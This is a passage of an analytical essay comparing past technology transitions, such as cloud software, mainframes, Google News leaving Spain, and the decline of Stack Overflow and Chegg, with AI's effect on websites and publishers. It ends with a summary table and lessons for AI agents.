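When Salesforce started in 1999, it promoted "the end of software," meaning the end of installed programs. Its yearly revenue passed $1 billion almost ten years later. Revenue at Siebel Systems, which led the market for customer databases, fell from about $2 billion in 2001 to $1.3 billion in 2004, and Oracle agreed to buy the company the next year. The technology crash of those years also contributed to Siebel's decline.

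Most large vendors survived by changing how they charged. Adobe announced in 2013 that it would sell new versions of its design programs only by subscription. Its revenue fell from $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, and its profit fell by about two-thirds. By 2015 revenue had passed its 2012 level. A vendor that moves from per-seat to usage-based pricing may likewise look as if it is failing for a year or two.

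Installed software has not disappeared either. SAP plans to provide standard support for its older business programs until the end of 2027, 28 years after Salesforce was founded.

#### Mainframes under everything else

The mainframe, a large central computer that many people share, has outlasted repeated predictions that it would disappear. Stewart Alsop, a technology columnist, wrote in 1991 that the last one would be unplugged on March 15, 1996. IBM released a new mainframe in 2025.

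Banks kept their mainframes because the programs worked and a failed replacement could lock customers out of their accounts. They added cash machines, websites and phone apps on top. Reuters reported in 2017 that 43 percent of banking systems were built on COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Most customers don't know these programs exist, and people who use agents may similarly forget that a payroll system exists.

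Mainframe software survived, but it was not a growing business for everyone. Most new programs ran on other machines, and the companies that wrote them won the new customers.

### When Google News left Spain

In 2014, Spain provided one of the few tests of what happens to websites when they suddenly lose a major source of links. A new law required news aggregators, which collect headlines and extracts from many papers, to pay publishers for the extracts. Publishers could not waive the payment, even if they wanted the traffic. Google closed its Spanish news service on December 16, shortly before the law took effect.

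Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records to measure the effect:

1. They identified people in Spain who had used Google News before it closed.
2. They matched each one with a person who had not used it but who read similar news in similar amounts after the closure.
3. They compared what the two groups had read before the closure. Since the groups behaved alike without Google News, the earlier difference was probably due to it.

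The Google News closure reduced its users' total news reading, including views of the Google News front page, by about 20 percent. Their page views on publishers' sites fell by 10 percent. Small publishers suffered most of the loss. Page views at large publishers did not change significantly overall, because people opened their home pages more often but read fewer of their articles. Readers particularly missed out on breaking news and subjects that their favourite papers covered poorly.

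The records covered only people who used Microsoft's products on desktop computers. But *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) found a similar effect in data on whole sites. It compared Spanish news sites with French and Italian ones and found that daily visits to the Spanish sites fell by 8 to 14 percent. Calzada and Gil wrote on VoxEU that the effect grew during the first six weeks.

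Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after the country changed its law to let publishers negotiate individually. Both studies appeared before then, so they cannot show whether small papers recovered their readers.

In October 2014, more than 200 publishers in Germany refused to let Google show extracts for free, and Google cut their listings down to headlines. The publishers soon gave in. Axel Springer, one of the largest, said that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40 percent and visits from Google News by 80 percent.

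These results support the claim that small sites depend on links more than large ones do, but they do not imply that AI Overviews also help publishers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* points out that a news aggregator mostly directs people to articles, while an AI Overview can answer the question itself. For example, a commuter who sees a headline about a train strike will want to open the story, but she may not need to if a summary lists the cancelled trains.

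Spain's experience is also a warning for publishers who hope to make Google pay by acting together. The law united all Spanish publishers, and Google responded by closing Google News there. But Google News carried no advertising in Spain, so Google lost little by closing it. AI Overviews are part of Google's main source of income, and removing them from a country could send users to ChatGPT.

### The sites that AI reached first

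#### Stack Overflow

Programmers used to post questions on Stack Overflow and wait for other programmers to answer. ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions in seconds. The yearly counts in the table come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
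| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,000 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* partly attributes the decline to moderation that made newcomers feel unwelcome. The site's archive was also growing, so many people could find an old answer without asking.

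The earlier decline explains only a small part of the later drop. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions posted each year fell by about 260,000 a year. At that rate, people would have posted about 558,000 questions in 2025, but they posted 80 percent fewer than that.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, give better evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that it was less likely to affect. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which it did badly at the time. Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 16 percent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent within six months. The study ends in June 2023, so it cannot say how much of the later collapse was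 due to AI. Some of it may have fed on itself, because people stop asking when few others are there to answer.

Simple questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Their analysis was mostly about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent.

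Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share of all questions rises. If those percentages applied to the whole site, people posted about 16,700 advanced questions in an average month of 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, when the site received 3,314 questions in all. By this rough estimate, the number of advanced questions also fell by nearly 90 percent.

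Early results had looked better because questions that combined topics in new ways increased, but that growth evidently did not last. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research in which these questions rose by 3.9 percent in the months after ChatGPT's launch, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent.

AI models became much better at programming even as people posted less on the site that had helped to train them. This counts against the prediction that AI answers soon get worse when people stop publishing. But programming is a favourable case, because a computer can check the answers. Programmers also still had to ask people about new tools. Han and colleagues found that the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew almost 19-fold.

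#### Chegg

Chegg sold students worked solutions to textbook problems and answers from experts for about $15 to $20 a month. Its revenue was $767 million in 2022. In May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was affecting the number of new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day.

Chegg's revenue held up longer than its shares did. It fell 7 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024. It then fell 39 percent in 2025, to $376.9 million, according to Chegg (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $46.5 million, down 40 percent from a year earlier, and income from academic services had halved. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) quotes Rosensweig as saying that AI had "hit our business hard".

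Chegg had 5.3 million subscribers in the spring of 2022 and 2.6 million in the spring of 2025. In February 2026 it said only that its main study service had "more than a million students".

Chegg cut 441 jobs in June 2024 and 319 that November. It dismissed another 22 percent of its staff in May 2025 (Slashdot, *Chegg Slashes 45% of Workforce, Blames 'New Realities of AI'*, 2025). In October 2025 it cut 388 more jobs, 45 percent of its remaining workforce (Lutz, *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock*, 2025).

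Chegg lost business because students could ask ChatGPT instead of subscribing, and because those who searched Google for a homework problem were less likely to reach its site. Chegg said in autumn 2025 that lower traffic had reduced its subscriber numbers and advertising income, but that existing subscribers tended to stay. It was therefore running short of new customers, which subscription newspapers also fear.

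AI does not explain all of Chegg's fall in value. The shares had lost about three-quarters of their peak price before ChatGPT existed, because demand from students studying at home during the pandemic had faded. But revenue was almost the same in 2022 as in 2021, so most of the decline in the business came later.

Chegg hoped to replace the lost income with courses in work skills and languages. In February it forecast that this part of the company would grow by at least 10 percent in 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue fell by 6 percent.

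#### Reddit

Reddit also consists largely of questions and answers that people write for free, and AI Overviews cite it often. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit.

A study of Reddit relied on Google's rule of listing the site's adult communities in ordinary search results but not using them in AI Overviews. It compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones, before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Relative to the adult communities, daily comments in the general ones rose by 12 percent, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

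About a quarter of the estimated rise in comments comes from a fall in commenting in the adult communities, from 32.3 to 28.8 comments a day. If something else caused that fall, the true effect of AI Overviews is smaller than estimated. Comments can also rise while visits fall, if a few people write more and many others stop reading.

The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experiences as in those that mostly offer facts. Someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may discover a discussion through a summary and want to read 50 people disagreeing about it, while someone who asks for the capital of France has no reason to read beyond the summary.

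Google's AI Mode weakened this advantage. After Google launched it worldwide in August 2025, experience-based communities lost their extra gain in comments, and their extra gain in commenters fell by 59 percent. People could now ask the AI follow-up questions instead of opening the discussion. Reddit's search visits were falling by late 2026, although its advertising revenue was still growing.

People's reasons for writing partly explain the contrast with Stack Overflow. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not noticeably on Reddit. The earlier researchers attributed this difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. Stack Overflow's rules discourage chat and personal opinion, so a person who already has the answer has little reason to visit.

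### What the cases share, and where AI differs

| Case | Period | What declined | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Web agents | 2001–2006 | The plan for web-wide ontologies | Labels that search engines reward |
| Wired's "dead" web | From 2010 | The web's share of time on phones | Websites for search, shopping and work |
| Messaging bots | 2016–2018 | Most of the bots | Small apps inside WeChat |
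| Voice assistants | From 2011 | Hopes of replacing apps | Alarms, music and other short tasks |
| ChatGPT plugins | 2023–2024 | The plugins | The idea, in later ChatGPT apps |
| Printed Britannica | 1990–2012 | Printed sets and the sales force | School and online products |
| Travel agents | 2000–2014 | About 40% of jobs | Complicated trips and reservation systems |
| Installed software | From 1999 | Siebel and one-time licences | Most large vendors |
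| Mainframes | From 1991 | Their share of new programs | Core banking systems |
| Google News in Spain | 2014–2022 | Visits to small news sites | Visits to large news sites |
| Stack Overflow | From 2022 | Nearly all new questions | The archive |
| Chegg | From 2022 | More than half of revenue | A smaller business |
| Reddit | From 2024 | Search visits, by late 2026 | Discussion and advertising income |

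How fast people left a product depended on how hard it was to replace. A student can replace Chegg in one evening, and Chegg lost half its yearly revenue in three years. Replacing a bank's ledger puts customers' money at risk, and many banks have put it off for decades. Like a bank's ledger, payroll and accounting software is harder to replace than a site that answers single questions, such as Chegg.

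The interfaces that failed usually offered less than the screens they were meant to replace. Bots and voice assistants misunderstood people, and Lucy's agent needed specially prepared pages that nobody had made. AI agents have largely overcome both problems, so those failures are weak evidence about whether agents will succeed. Grover's pizza menu is better evidence because it was quicker than conversation for reasons unrelated to the bot's intelligence.

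Earlier replacements also either funded what they offered or did not need to. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote new articles, so the site did not depend on Britannica keeping its editors. Booking sites send hotels paying guests. AI search depends on publishers to keep reporting what has changed, but it sends them fewer of the visits that pay for that work. None of the older cases shows what happens when a replacement reduces the income of the sources it depends on, and Stack Overflow shows it only for programming, where machines can check their own answers.

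AI could also make old systems easier to replace. Banks kept COBOL partly because few people could read it and rewriting it was expensive. An AI agent can read the old program, write a new one and compare their results on millions of past transactions. A bank would still have to accept the risk of switching, but it would have less reason to delay.
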